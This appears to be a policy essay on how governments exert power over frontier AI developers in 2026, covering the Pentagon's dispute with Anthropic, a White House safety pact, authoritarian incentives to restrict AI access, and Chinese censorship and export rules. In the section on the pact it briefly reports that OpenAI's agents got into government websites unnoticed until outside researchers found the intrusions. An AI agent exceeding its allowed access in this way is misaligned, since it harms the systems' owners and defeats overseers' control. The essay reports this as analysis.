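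Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explains that the Pentagon applied the label twice, under two different laws. The company therefore fought in two courts, with opposite results. A federal court in San Francisco suspended one label on 26 March. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the same court ruled against the Pentagon in August, finding that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government then told the appeals court in Washington that this ruling was irrelevant to the other label, because the two rested on different statutes. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other label by two votes to one.

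*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, one of the majority, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing security work. His reasoning matters beyond this case because developers' control over design gives them an advantage over anyone who only buys their systems, and a new contract would not remove it. A government that followed this reasoning to its conclusion would want to control the weights itself and have its own people who could train them.

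Anthropic kept its two prohibitions but lost the Pentagon's business. The Pentagon proved that it could exclude Anthropic, but it never got Claude for every lawful purpose and had to remove a model it was already using. It could do without Claude because other developers would sell to it. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Competition among developers gives any one company less power over its customers, and it also makes it easier for a state to punish a developer that refuses its demands. Hegseth would have had a much harder choice if Anthropic had been two years ahead of every other developer.

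### A pact without an inspector

On 29 September about 20 executives and investors went to lunch at the White House and signed a "morally binding" safety commitment, which Trump signed too. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), it says companies should put controls on models during training, name a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor, who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg said this committee would be each company's board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone for ignoring the commitment.

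A board provides weak oversight when the chief executive can replace its members, as Zuckerberg can at Meta. Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would deal with any regulatory problems. He also suggested a ten-person committee to oversee the industry, but didn't say who would sit on it or what it could do.

The government let the companies police themselves at a strange time. In June it had shut down two models over a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, exposed nothing new. Its September decision came just after OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI systems that act on their own, had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed.

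The companies therefore had more power than the government in everyday supervision. But the government kept its emergency powers, and Lutnick could still reimpose the June controls. At the end of the year, American officials could stop a model abruptly but had no regular way to find out whether they should.

### Countries cut off from American models

Foreign governments had no more warning of the order in June than Anthropic did. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks but hurt the people defending against them, and that it angered Europeans. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said that the EU needed AI of its own. But Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, thinks that the order, whether justified or misguided, was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The motive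 matters a lot to a government trying to judge whether Washington will issue such an order again, though a hospital that loses its software may not care why.

The Lowy Institute in Australia pointed out that while American companies answer to American law, no court can make one state keep supplying another. It suggested that Australia use its minerals and renewable energy to gain a foothold in the supply chain, and that smaller countries act together. Before the order, Leicht had proposed more specifically that a country could offer cheap electricity to American data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best models, then cut the power if the company running them broke its promise.

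Such a deal would give the company a reason to lobby Washington. The deal would not have kept Fable running on 12 June, because Anthropic would have had to comply whatever its contracts abroad required, and it did so within hours. Leicht also expects access to get scarcer for reasons that no treaty can fix. Each extra user of a frontier model takes up chips that someone else wants, whereas an extra copy of ordinary software costs almost nothing.

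Countries that can't rely on American models can look elsewhere. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, which may be worse but are better than nothing. In India, Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* connects the June events to AI sovereignty. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. The release of GLM-5.2 a day after the order supports their argument, but China has its own export limits, so its companies may not always share their models so freely.

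The American veto therefore gives officials power over particular companies and over anyone who needs the best model available now, but much less power over what the rest of the world can do six months from now.

### Khodorkovsky and Ma

Two older cases show how much power political leaders can have over the wealthy. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and ran Yukos, one of its largest oil companies. He had financed opposition parties and publicly challenged President Putin over corruption. Police arrested him that October. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion from Yukos, and the state auctioned its main production unit to an unknown company that the state oil firm Rosneft bought within days. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

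Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also controlled Ant Group, a payments and lending company. In October 2020 he criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities halted Ant's sale of about $34 billion in shares, two days before trading was due to begin. Regulators then made Ant reorganise. In January 2023 the company announced changes that cut Ma's share of the votes from more than half to about 6%.

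Ma had owned only about a tenth of Ant, so he lost far more control than wealth. Khodorkovsky lost both, along with his freedom. The Russian state wanted his company's oil, which the same wells and workers could produce under a new owner, while the Chinese state wanted Ant to obey its regulators and didn't need to run it. An AI developer's data centres can change hands as oil wells do, but its staff can leave, and its models soon fall behind without them. A government that understood this would probably make a developer obey its regulators, as China did with Ant, rather than take it over.

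People cite these cases so often because the officials won. In the 1990s, Khodorkovsky acquired Yukos for a few hundred million dollars from a weak government that needed the support of rich bankers. Anyone who studied Russia in 1996 might have concluded that rich people prevail over government officials.

### Would independent courts make a difference?

The Yukos case doesn't apply to a country where judges can rule against the government. Russian courts approved what the state did to Yukos, and Russia refused to pay the $50 billion that arbitrators in The Hague awarded the company's main shareholders in 2014. Ma had no realistic prospect of a judge ordering the share sale to go ahead. Anthropic, by contrast, won a ruling against the Pentagon within a month of its designation, and Amodei could refuse the defence secretary without fearing arrest.

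The Ant case is a closer parallel. Officials stopped Ma with a regulatory decision rather than a trial, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic worked in much the same way. Independent courts protect companies best when a government tries to take something permanently, because the company has time to sue and the court can order it returned. They are less useful against a short interruption. By the time Commerce lifted its order, a week after the first lawsuit, it had already obtained concessions from Anthropic. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security, and a government that can use several statutes can lose under one and win under another, as the Pentagon did.

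American law also protects owners' money better than their control. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so shareholders of a nationalised developer could expect to be paid, but it gives them no comparable right to decide who may use a model in the meantime.

### Dependence, lobbying and alliance

Governments need the companies in ways that Russia never needed Yukos's managers. In its settlement with Commerce, Anthropic agreed to provide engineers to work alongside government testers and computing power for the testers to use, presumably because the government did not have enough of its own. Officials who drive researchers abroad or into other jobs lose the expertise they depend on. Rozenshtein makes this point about foreign staff, whom a lasting control on model weights would shut out of their own laboratories. This dependence protects companies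 more against a government that wants to use their models than against one that only wants to stop a rival or a critic.

Lobbying has been more effective on rules than in emergencies. Something persuaded Trump to drop the May draft, and the companies got a very mild commitment in September. That same week, Amodei dined with Trump and took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the leader of the Senate. But the companies' influence did not prevent the order of 12 June.

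Governments and AI companies may also share too many interests for it to be useful to ask which side is winning. Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models a few days before Commerce used one against him, although he wanted outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. Since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, and Görgen notes that nobody yet knows how it will fit with the White House pact. Officials can offer companies freedom from inspection in return for early access and expert help, and both sides might prefer that exchange to a fight.

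People outside the arrangement would then lose out. Under the June order, officials and developers together pick the trusted partners who get a model early, and neither has to publish the list. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could give its own party's national committee the newest model before an election and leave out the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to know under a secret framework. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the whole question of access quietly moving out of open politics.

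A statute with published standards and a right of appeal would make such favours riskier. Rozenshtein, the Center for American Progress and Anthropic have all asked for something like it. But Congress would have to write it, and its leaders hear regularly from both the president and the companies.

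## Why an authoritarian government might keep frontier AI from its population

The American order of June 2026 targeted foreigners, but a government that voters can't remove and courts can't overrule might target its own people instead. It could deny ordinary people any access to frontier models, or filter their access by giving them a censored version that may also record what they ask. It could also set up tiered access, with better models for approved groups such as ministries, state companies or favoured businesses.

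The case for expecting some restriction of this kind goes as follows:

1. Advanced AI strengthens whoever uses it.
2. Rulers survive by being stronger than their rivals and their citizens.
3. Rulers put up with capable citizens partly because the state lives off what they produce, and AI will make the state less dependent on them.
4. Rulers can keep frontier AI from the population at a cost they can bear.
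5. So rulers who want to survive will restrict access to it.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, because AI might strengthen everyone. If the ruler and the citizens both became ten times as powerful, the balance of power between them would not change. Restriction helps a ruler only if shared AI would strengthen citizens or rivals more than it strengthens the ruler. Most of the evidence on who would gain more comes from older technologies, such as railways, newspapers and facial recognition.

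### What AI does for the police

The best evidence that AI can strengthen a ruler comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial-recognition AI in the same prefectures (subdivisions of provinces). When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

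Places with the most unrest buy the most police AI, which makes it hard to tell whether the software works. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get around this problem. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local thunder, rain and wind helped to predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. Police can't control the weather, so the researchers could compare how much unrest the same conditions produced in places with more or less police AI.

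Weather that favoured unrest had about a quarter less effect on unrest where the police's stock of AI contracts was one standard deviation larger. Where the police had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras, an increase of the same size cut the effect by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI contracts held by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, also made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from police use of AI.

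The one-quarter figure is rather uncertain. In the baseline calculation it meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance, though the evidence is stronger when the calculation accounts for differences in population. AI purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so police forces that buy AI may also do other things that discourage protest. Beraja and colleagues checked several possibilities, including past unrest and the career ambitions of local politicians, and none explained the result. They do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

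Police forces also hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition software, and more of their recruits went to desk jobs. But the software saves only a little of the labour that repression takes. In *AI and democracy* (2026), Lionel Page notes that the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants towards the end, or one for every 60 inhabitants. People had to read the letters and listen to the tapes. Language models could do much of that work, so a ruler could watch everyone without recruiting so many people.

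Beraja and colleagues did not study what happens when citizens get AI as well. Page suggests it might help people check a politician's claims against the evidence, or against what the politician said last year. In Brazil, activists built a program called Rosie that looks through the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes the suspicious ones. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to research political questions improved their knowledge about as much as an ordinary internet search did. A ruler who already tolerates search engines would therefore have little reason to fear this particular use.

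### Would AI help people to organise?

Well-informed citizens threaten a ruler much more if they can act together. In *Development and Democracy*, Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2005) asked why so many autocracies had grown richer without becoming freer. Growth gives potential opponents money, education and better ways to communicate, but they still have to spread information, recruit members, choose leaders and agree on a plan.

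Bueno de Mesquita and Downs use the term "coordination goods" for public goods that help political opponents coordinate but matter relatively little to economic growth. They list political rights such as free speech and assembly, wider human rights such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, a free press, and broad access to higher education. A clever autocrat restricts these while still providing roads, clinics and primary schools. Cuba under Fidel Castro and North Korea under Kim Jong Il both suppressed coordination goods, yet Cuba had good public health care and North Korea reported a literacy rate above 95%.

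They tested the idea on about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999. By their estimate, allowing a free press and civil liberties reduced an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year by about 15 to 20%. Other public goods either made no difference to its survival or improved it. Governments could also keep their economies growing while they suppressed coordination goods, except at the highest levels of income per person. The survival figure may overstate the danger of a free press, because a government that is already losing power may allow more criticism than it would like. The data also end before most people in these countries had used the internet.

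Frontier AI is a productive tool, like a road, but it can also do some of the work of a press or a university. A dissident can use a good model to learn law and economics, translate texts, keep membership lists and plan a march. A ruler who bans it to stop the march also takes it away from factories. But a model can't replace the right to assemble, because it can't protect demonstrators from arrest.

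Filtering aims to block political uses of a technology and leave the economic ones alone, but this is harder with a language model than with earlier software. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs describe an early example from the 2000s, when China made Microsoft block words such as "freedom" and "democracy" in its blogging software. A request to a language model can serve a political purpose without using any such words. For example, a request to find 500 volunteers, assign them to street corners and print a leaflet could come from the organisers of a protest or a music festival. A filter strict enough to stop every disguised request would also block a lot of ordinary business.

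### When elites have blocked technology

Rulers have sometimes rejected whole technologies. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) reports that Russia built only one railway line during the 30-year reign of Nicholas I, whose government feared that industry would gather revolutionary workers in cities. Emperor Francis I of Austria refused a plan for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Both states gave up tax revenue they could have used.

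Acemoglu and Robinson argue that such rulers feared losing power rather than money. If they had been sure of staying in office, they could have let industry grow and taxed it. Britain's landed aristocracy kept its political power and did not resist industrialisation, even though industry reduced the value of its land.

In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, at a cost that depends partly on luck. The ruler's security after adopting the technology is μ, and γ measures how much safer the ruler would be without the upheaval that the technology brings. When γ is 1, the upheaval makes no difference. The ruler's chances of staying in power are:

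- ½ + μ after adopting the technology
- ½ + γμ − (α − 1) after blocking it

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The term (α − 1) reflects citizens' resentment at missing out on the extra output. Since the ruler's income grows with output, the ruler adopts the technology if α times the first chance is at least as large as the second. Suppose that γ is 2 and that the technology would raise output by 10%, so α is 1.1.

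| Ruler's position | μ | Chance of staying after adopting | Chance of staying after blocking | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 55% | 50% | 0.605 | 0.50 | Adopt |
| In between | 0.25 | 75% | 90% | 0.825 | 0.90 | Block |
| Secure | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

Only a ruler who is fairly secure but could still lose power blocks the technology, because a weak ruler can't risk disappointing the public and a very secure one has nothing to fear from change. If this is right, the most entrenched dictators may be fairly willing to let people use AI, and those whose hold on power was recently threatened may be the most restrictive.

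The size of the gain matters too. If the technology raised output by 50% instead of 10%, the ruler in the middle row would easily adopt it, at 1.125 to 0.50. AI could well be that productive, which seems to count against the prediction that rulers will restrict it, but only if they have to release it into the economy to get the extra output. Acemoglu and Robinson's ruler has to do this, just as a tsar could not have factories without factory workers. But a ruler with state-owned data centres could use AI for administration, policing and much of industry while the public has no access to it. The model therefore gives good reasons to think that rulers will want AI, but it is much less useful for predicting whether they will share it.

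In two extensions of the model, rulers are more likely to block a new technology when they have a large income that doesn't depend on it, and when the workforce has few skills to use with it. An oil state would meet both conditions if AI had removed most of the value of its citizens' skills. Rulers are less likely to block the technology when a more advanced foreign power threatens to invade. Russia began building railways on a large scale after losing the Crimean War, and Japan's rulers turned to industry after an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853. Acemoglu and Robinson call their reading of these cases speculative.

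Japan's government handed much of the country's industry to a few wealthy families in close contact with the state and wrote a constitution that kept a small group in charge. Tiered access to AI would follow the same plan. A handful of trusted companies would produce the growth, and the foreign threat would be the reason to hurry.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a ruler collects revenue of 100 a year if the population has no access to frontier AI, and 140 if it has full access. The ruler's yearly chance of losing office is 2% without access and 10% with it, and the ruler values office at 1,000. The ruler's payoff is the revenue minus the chance of losing office multiplied by the value of office.

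| Policy | Revenue | Chance of losing office | Expected loss | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 100 | 2% | 20 | 80 |
| Full access | 140 | 10% | 100 | 40 |
| Access with surveillance and filtering | 140 | 4% | 40 | 100 |
| The same, once people's work is nearly worthless | 105 | 4% | 40 | 65 |

Denying access is worth 80 to the government, while allowing full access is worth 40. If surveillance and filtering can cut the added risk from eight points to two, allowing access is worth 100 and becomes the better choice. But if AI also makes the population's work nearly worthless, so that access adds only 5 to revenue, allowing access is worth 65 even with these controls, and denial is better again.

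A ruler gains from allowing access whenever the revenue it adds exceeds the added risk times the value of office. If access adds 40, the ruler can accept up to four extra points of risk. If it adds 5, the limit is half a point, and few surveillance systems are likely to keep the added risk that low. A government might therefore allow access in the early years of AI, when people with good tools produce more, and withdraw it later, when machines can do the work without them. Liberal rules today would be weak evidence of what the same government will do in ten years.

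AI could also raise the value of office. Rulers have usually risked losing power to old age, rebellious officers or economic crises. If AI helped a ruler or a ruling party hold power for much longer, office might be worth 3,000 instead of 1,000. Filtered access at the original revenue of 140 would then give 20 and denial 40, so the ruler would choose denial even though people's work was as valuable as before.

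The example leaves out tiered access, which could give the ruler a higher payoff than any policy in the table. Suppose holding office is still worth 1,000, and a small approved group could produce 35 of the extra 40 while adding only one point of risk. The ruler's payoff would then be 105. Real governments can choose between many such combinations, so the all-or-nothing choice is probably the least realistic part of the example. The example also treats the ruler as one person who keeps all the gains, but rulers depend on people who want a share.

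### Rivals inside the palace

A ruler may have more to fear from a general with frontier AI than from a student with it. Egorov and Sonin's survey of research on dictatorships, *The Political Economics of Non-Democracy*, lists palace coups and the collapse of a ruler's own coalition alongside mass protests and revolutions. An interior minister with private AI analysts could plan a coup without telling any officer until the last day. A ruler might therefore allow the public a filtered chatbot but forbid ministers to use any model that the palace can't monitor.

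Egorov and Sonin discuss dictators who hire loyal people for posts that require competence. Giving a powerful minister a weak AI model has the same drawback, because the ministry will do its work badly.

AI could also help a ruler replace established insiders. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview about his research, the political scientist Kaire (2026) explains why about half of all autocracies became more repressive after opening their economies. Party officials and military officers feared that newly rich outsiders would push their way into power. Leaders who depended on these insiders reassured them by cracking down on the opposition. Mexico's presidents, for example, repressed opponents they had tolerated for years. Leaders whose insiders were weak did not need to do this.

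Kaire sees a possible parallel in China's AI industry. One of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the new commission that oversees science and technology, and the state has promoted AI companies that follow Xi's priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. The heads of the favoured companies could become a new elite whose success depends on Xi, so he would depend less on the party's old guard. Kaire says nobody knows yet to what extent this is happening.

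The results for companies in Beraja and colleagues' study suggest how such an elite might grow. Two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, an AI company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. About half of them were for commercial customers, and the company also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts can bring a company both money and data, which it can use to build products for shops and banks. Its owners then have a good reason to want the government to stay in power, because it pays them.

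A ruler who wants the support of such companies can't deny everyone AI, because the companies need customers. Tiered access works better, because the ruler can give the best models to friends and take them away from anyone who becomes too independent. Kaire's account of economic reform also suggests that wider access could come with harsher repression. A leader who lets new businesses use powerful AI may have to reassure nervous generals by arresting more dissidents.

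This strategy is risky because an elite that owes everything to the ruler may not stay dependent on him. Whoever trains the models can decide whom they obey, so the heads of AI companies could become more dangerous to the ruler than the officials they helped to push aside. A ruler could respond by playing several companies against each other, but then more people would know how to build such systems.

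### What restriction would cost the ruler

The most obvious objection is that restricting AI would slow growth. The example includes this effect but may understate it. Much of the value of a general-purpose tool comes from uses that nobody planned, such as a farmer working out how to diagnose a sick cow or a clerk automating half of an office. A planning ministry with excellent AI might find some of these uses, but it would first have to know about the problems. The effect on growth also builds up over time, because a generation that grows up without good models will have fewer people able to improve them. The objection is much weaker if AI gets good enough to find the uses and do the work itself.

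Foreign competition may be a better reason for a ruler to allow access, since a ruler whose country falls behind can lose office as well as revenue. In the last row of the table, filtered access is worth 65 and denial 80. If denial weakened the country enough to raise the ruler's chance of losing office by three percentage points, denial would be worth only 50, less than access. A rise of one and a half points would make the two equal. Even a ruler with no use for the population's labour might share AI if sharing made the country stronger.

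A foreign threat might not push an authoritarian government to share frontier AI with its population, because the government could limit it to the army, laboratories and arms factories. In the nineteenth century, foreign threats pushed rulers to modernise society because modern armies needed railways, steel and men who could read. Building and using AI might require much less of society to modernise. A foreign threat would then be a reason to build AI quickly and a convenient excuse to keep it secret.

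Rulers also need information, and restriction can cut them off from it. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) argues that a partly free press helps a dictator supervise officials, because journalists expose the ones who steal or do their jobs badly. A dictator with plenty of oil can tolerate bad officials and has less need of journalists. Using data on countries over time, the paper finds that the media were less free in oil-rich economies, especially under undemocratic governments.

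Citizens with good AI could do a similar service. Residents of a provincial town running a program like Rosie might catch a corrupt mayor whom the central government would be glad to remove. A ruler who gives people only filtered models loses some of these reports, and officials who use the same models may start to believe them. But if AI companies came to supply the state's revenue as oil does, the ruler could tolerate more waste. The ruler could also use AI to audit officials directly, but the system would mostly read records written by the officials it is meant to catch.

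Banning chatbots also deprives a government of information it could collect by allowing filtered access. People tell chatbots about their debts, their illnesses and what they think of the local police chief, and a government that runs the chatbot can read all of this. Users who know they are being watched will be more careful, so the government would get a distorted picture, but probably still a better one than it would have under a ban. For a government with competent surveillance, this is a strong reason to prefer monitored access.

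All of this assumes that a state can restrict access. It can block foreign services and order domestic developers to filter their models, but copies of open-weight models will stay in circulation, and small ones run on a private computer. The restriction doesn't have to be perfect, however. A dissident with a smuggled model and one graphics card is much weaker than a ministry with a data centre, and a ban that ten careful people feel safe evading would still keep a movement small if it frightened off a million others. Enforcement would become harder if small models improved until a smuggled one was good enough for most purposes.

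The original argument therefore makes a fairly good case that rulers will want better AI than their people have, but a much weaker case that they will deny their people access entirely. Filtering and tiered access give a ruler most of the same protection while sacrificing less. Denial becomes attractive if the population's work loses nearly all its value, filters fail, and rivals abroad pose little danger. It also becomes attractive if office becomes so valuable that rulers won't accept even a small risk of losing it.

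### Telling security limits from regime protection

Any government that restricts AI will probably say it is protecting the public, and sometimes this will be true, since a model that can help someone make a virus is dangerous under a dictatorship too. Rulers rarely say they are protecting themselves, so outsiders have to judge a restriction's purpose from how it works.

| Question | Sign of a security limit | Sign of regime protection |
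|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt? | People whose work requires the model, under published rules | Loyal people, whatever their work |
| Does the limit expire? | It ends on a set date, or once safeguards exist, unless officials make the case again | It has no end date, or officials renew it without giving reasons |
| Do courts and opponents have access? | Judges, auditors and opposition parties can use the model on the same terms as officials | Only the ruler's side can use it |

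Suppose a government restricts a model that is good at designing viruses, saying it wants to prevent an epidemic. The restriction fits that purpose if vaccine researchers can apply to use the model and party newspapers can't. But if a party newspaper gets access and a university laboratory whose director has criticized the government doesn't, the government is probably worried about something other than viruses. Blocking questions about the history of strikes would also suggest another motive, since it wouldn't help prevent an epidemic.

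None of these signs is conclusive. A permanent limit on help with biological weapons could reflect a sincere concern about a lasting danger, and a ruler can renew a temporary limit every year for decades. Access for judges is weak evidence in a country where judges follow the government's orders. Access for the ruler's opponents may be a better test, because a ruler who gives them the same tools as the governing party takes a risk. Even then, the ruler might record everything they type, so they would need to run the model on machines the government can't monitor.

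The same questions can be applied to the American measures of 2026, which came from a government that does face elections. The June order kept Fable from the president's friends as well as his critics, and although it had no fixed end date, officials lifted it within weeks. Neither its breadth nor its short duration suggests an attempt to hold on to power. Early access for "trusted partners" is harder to judge, because the partners' names can stay secret. A government with a genuine security reason could usually say what kinds of organisation qualify without helping an attacker.

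## What authoritarian governments have restricted so far

A government keeps frontier AI from its own people when it could let them use a very capable model but reserves it for officials or favoured groups. Denial would be the clearest evidence, if the government itself blocks the model and allows nothing comparable. Tiered access would also count if the approved groups got much more capable models, not just models with fewer forbidden subjects. Filtering is weaker evidence, because a censored model may still do almost everything its users need at work. An export limit is not evidence, because it applies to foreigners.

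China matters most because it is the only authoritarian country whose companies build models close to the frontier. Other authoritarian governments mostly decide which foreign models to allow.

### Why people in China can't open ChatGPT

China's internet filters block ChatGPT and Hugging Face, the American site where developers publish most open-weight models. In February 2023, Nikkei Asia reported that regulators had told two large companies, Tencent and Ant Group, not to offer ChatGPT through their apps.

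American developers also refuse Chinese customers. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began rejecting API requests from there. In September 2025, Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies wherever they operate. A student in Beijing would have no lawful access to ChatGPT even if the Chinese government stopped blocking it, so the student's lack of access is poor evidence of what the government wants.

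Chinese users also lose less from the block than it might seem, because domestic models are only months behind American ones. If that gap grew to several years, the same rules would seriously restrict their access to advanced AI.

### What a Chinese chatbot has to refuse

China regulates its own chatbots through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Developers must keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". Developers of services that could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before public release. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

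A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 explains how to test a model. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of the permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions must be about China's political system, its history, and its heroes and martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every sensitive question.

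A filter could pass this test and still refuse many harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is forbidden, a filter that only just passes would correctly refuse 950 out of a million requests, but it would also refuse 49,950 harmless ones, or about 53 for every correct refusal. Real filters probably do much better, because the test questions are borderline and most people ask about things like homework or spreadsheets. The 5% limit on refusing harmless questions still suggests that officials care about keeping chatbots useful.

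For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 political questions. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot each refused to answer about a third of them, while the American models refused fewer than 3%.

Part of this censorship is in the weights and part is in the service around them. In January 2025, users of DeepSeek's app watched it begin to answer political questions and then erase the text. People who download the weights avoid the app's filter and can train out some of the censorship in the model itself. A month later, the American AI company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. But people in China need a way around the national internet filters to download that version.

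The rules cover services for the public, so a company that uses a model only internally has more freedom. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* suggests that foreign firms limit their obligations by supplying AI to businesses instead of the public. The result is a mild form of tiered access. An engineer might use a less censored model at the office than at home, though the two models could have the same weights and be equally good at engineering.

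### How many people use it

The Chinese government is energetically promoting AI to its population, so it probably does not want to keep the technology from them. China had 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, according to its official internet survey, about twice as many as six months earlier. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% take-up for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and 90% by 2030. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the Communist Party cited this "AI-plus" programme again in October 2025, when it set out its priorities for the next five-year plan.

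Chinese companies also give away much of what they build. By August 2026, four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank. BOFIT says the developers hope to earn money by selling cloud and support services to companies that build products on their models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a national strategy of open development and rapid use across the economy. It leaves open whether Chinese leaders prefer this strategy or adopted it because American export controls had left their developers short of chips. If they adopted it because of the shortage, they might abandon it once they had enough chips.

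For now, this counts strongly against the claim that China keeps frontier AI from its own people. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people use models close to the best their country makes, and the state wants more people to do so. The state controls which subjects the models cover and can identify users, because they generally register with a phone number linked to their identity.

### The talks of July 2026

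The first reports of limits on China's best models concerned access by foreigners. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from 8 July, describes a month of meetings between officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks, led by the commerce ministry, covered closed and open models, including some unreleased ones. Officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

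Two of Reuters' sources said that officials were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, and feared Washington might use it against China. The government had already begun to keep AI companies in the country. In April it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders.

One proposal from this period does fit the restriction thesis. At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts suggested sorting open-source AI into tiers. Basic tools would need only a simple filing and more advanced ones a security review, while developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models within China or not release them publicly at all. Chinese people could still use a model kept within China, but not one that was never publicly released. If ministries could use an unreleased model anyway, the government would have access that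 the public lacked. But the roundtable was a discussion among scholars, and the government's own draft in October did not ban public release within China.

Meanwhile, President Xi Jinping was promoting Chinese AI abroad. On 17 July he told a conference in Shanghai that China would help other countries develop AI and spread its open-source models (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). Nearly 30 countries joined a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation at the same event.

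### The draft export catalogue

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with permission. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine, according to the official notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the ban on exporting prohibited technologies has no exceptions, while restricted ones are subject to a review under other regulations.

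Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives the thresholds in the annex to the notice. The table combines these thresholds with the prohibited items described in Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

| Technology | Proposed status | What the draft covers |
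|---|---|---|
| Large models | Restricted | At least 10^26 operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights), or a place in the world's top ten on leading public tests |
| AI agents | Restricted | Agents that can split a task into 20 or more steps, with at least 60 working at once and 200 tools |
| Computing clusters | Restricted | Technology for linking more than 10,000 AI chips |
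| AI chip design | Restricted | Designs at 14 nanometres or finer, and advanced packaging |
| Models trained on "core data" | Prohibited | Models offered as a service after training on data that the state considers vital to national security |
| Agents for sensitive uses | Prohibited | High-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure and core government work |
| Malicious code | Prohibited | AI that writes and alters malware |

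A model needs permission if it meets any one of the three conditions in the first row. The top-ten condition is the most unusual, because it depends on what competitors have built. A small, efficient model could need permission in October but not in March, if ten models had overtaken it by then. Chan names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters, though the ministries named none.

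Foreigners could keep using restricted models through APIs, websites and apps under an exemption for online access. In the ministry's statement, this exemption applies to restricted models, so a company could not rely on it to offer foreigners a model trained on core data. A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, but could get one automatically if it used its own overseas cloud instead. The rules would not cover technology that developers had already published, and new open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences.

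The draft is therefore almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which stopped foreigners from using two models whose weights they had never had. China would let foreigners use its best models but limit who could hold copies. The Chinese government would give up little control, because it can still order a developer to cut off foreigners who use a model online. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), another Reuters story, likewise suggests that the draft could let companies such as DeepSeek keep expanding abroad while giving officials more oversight.

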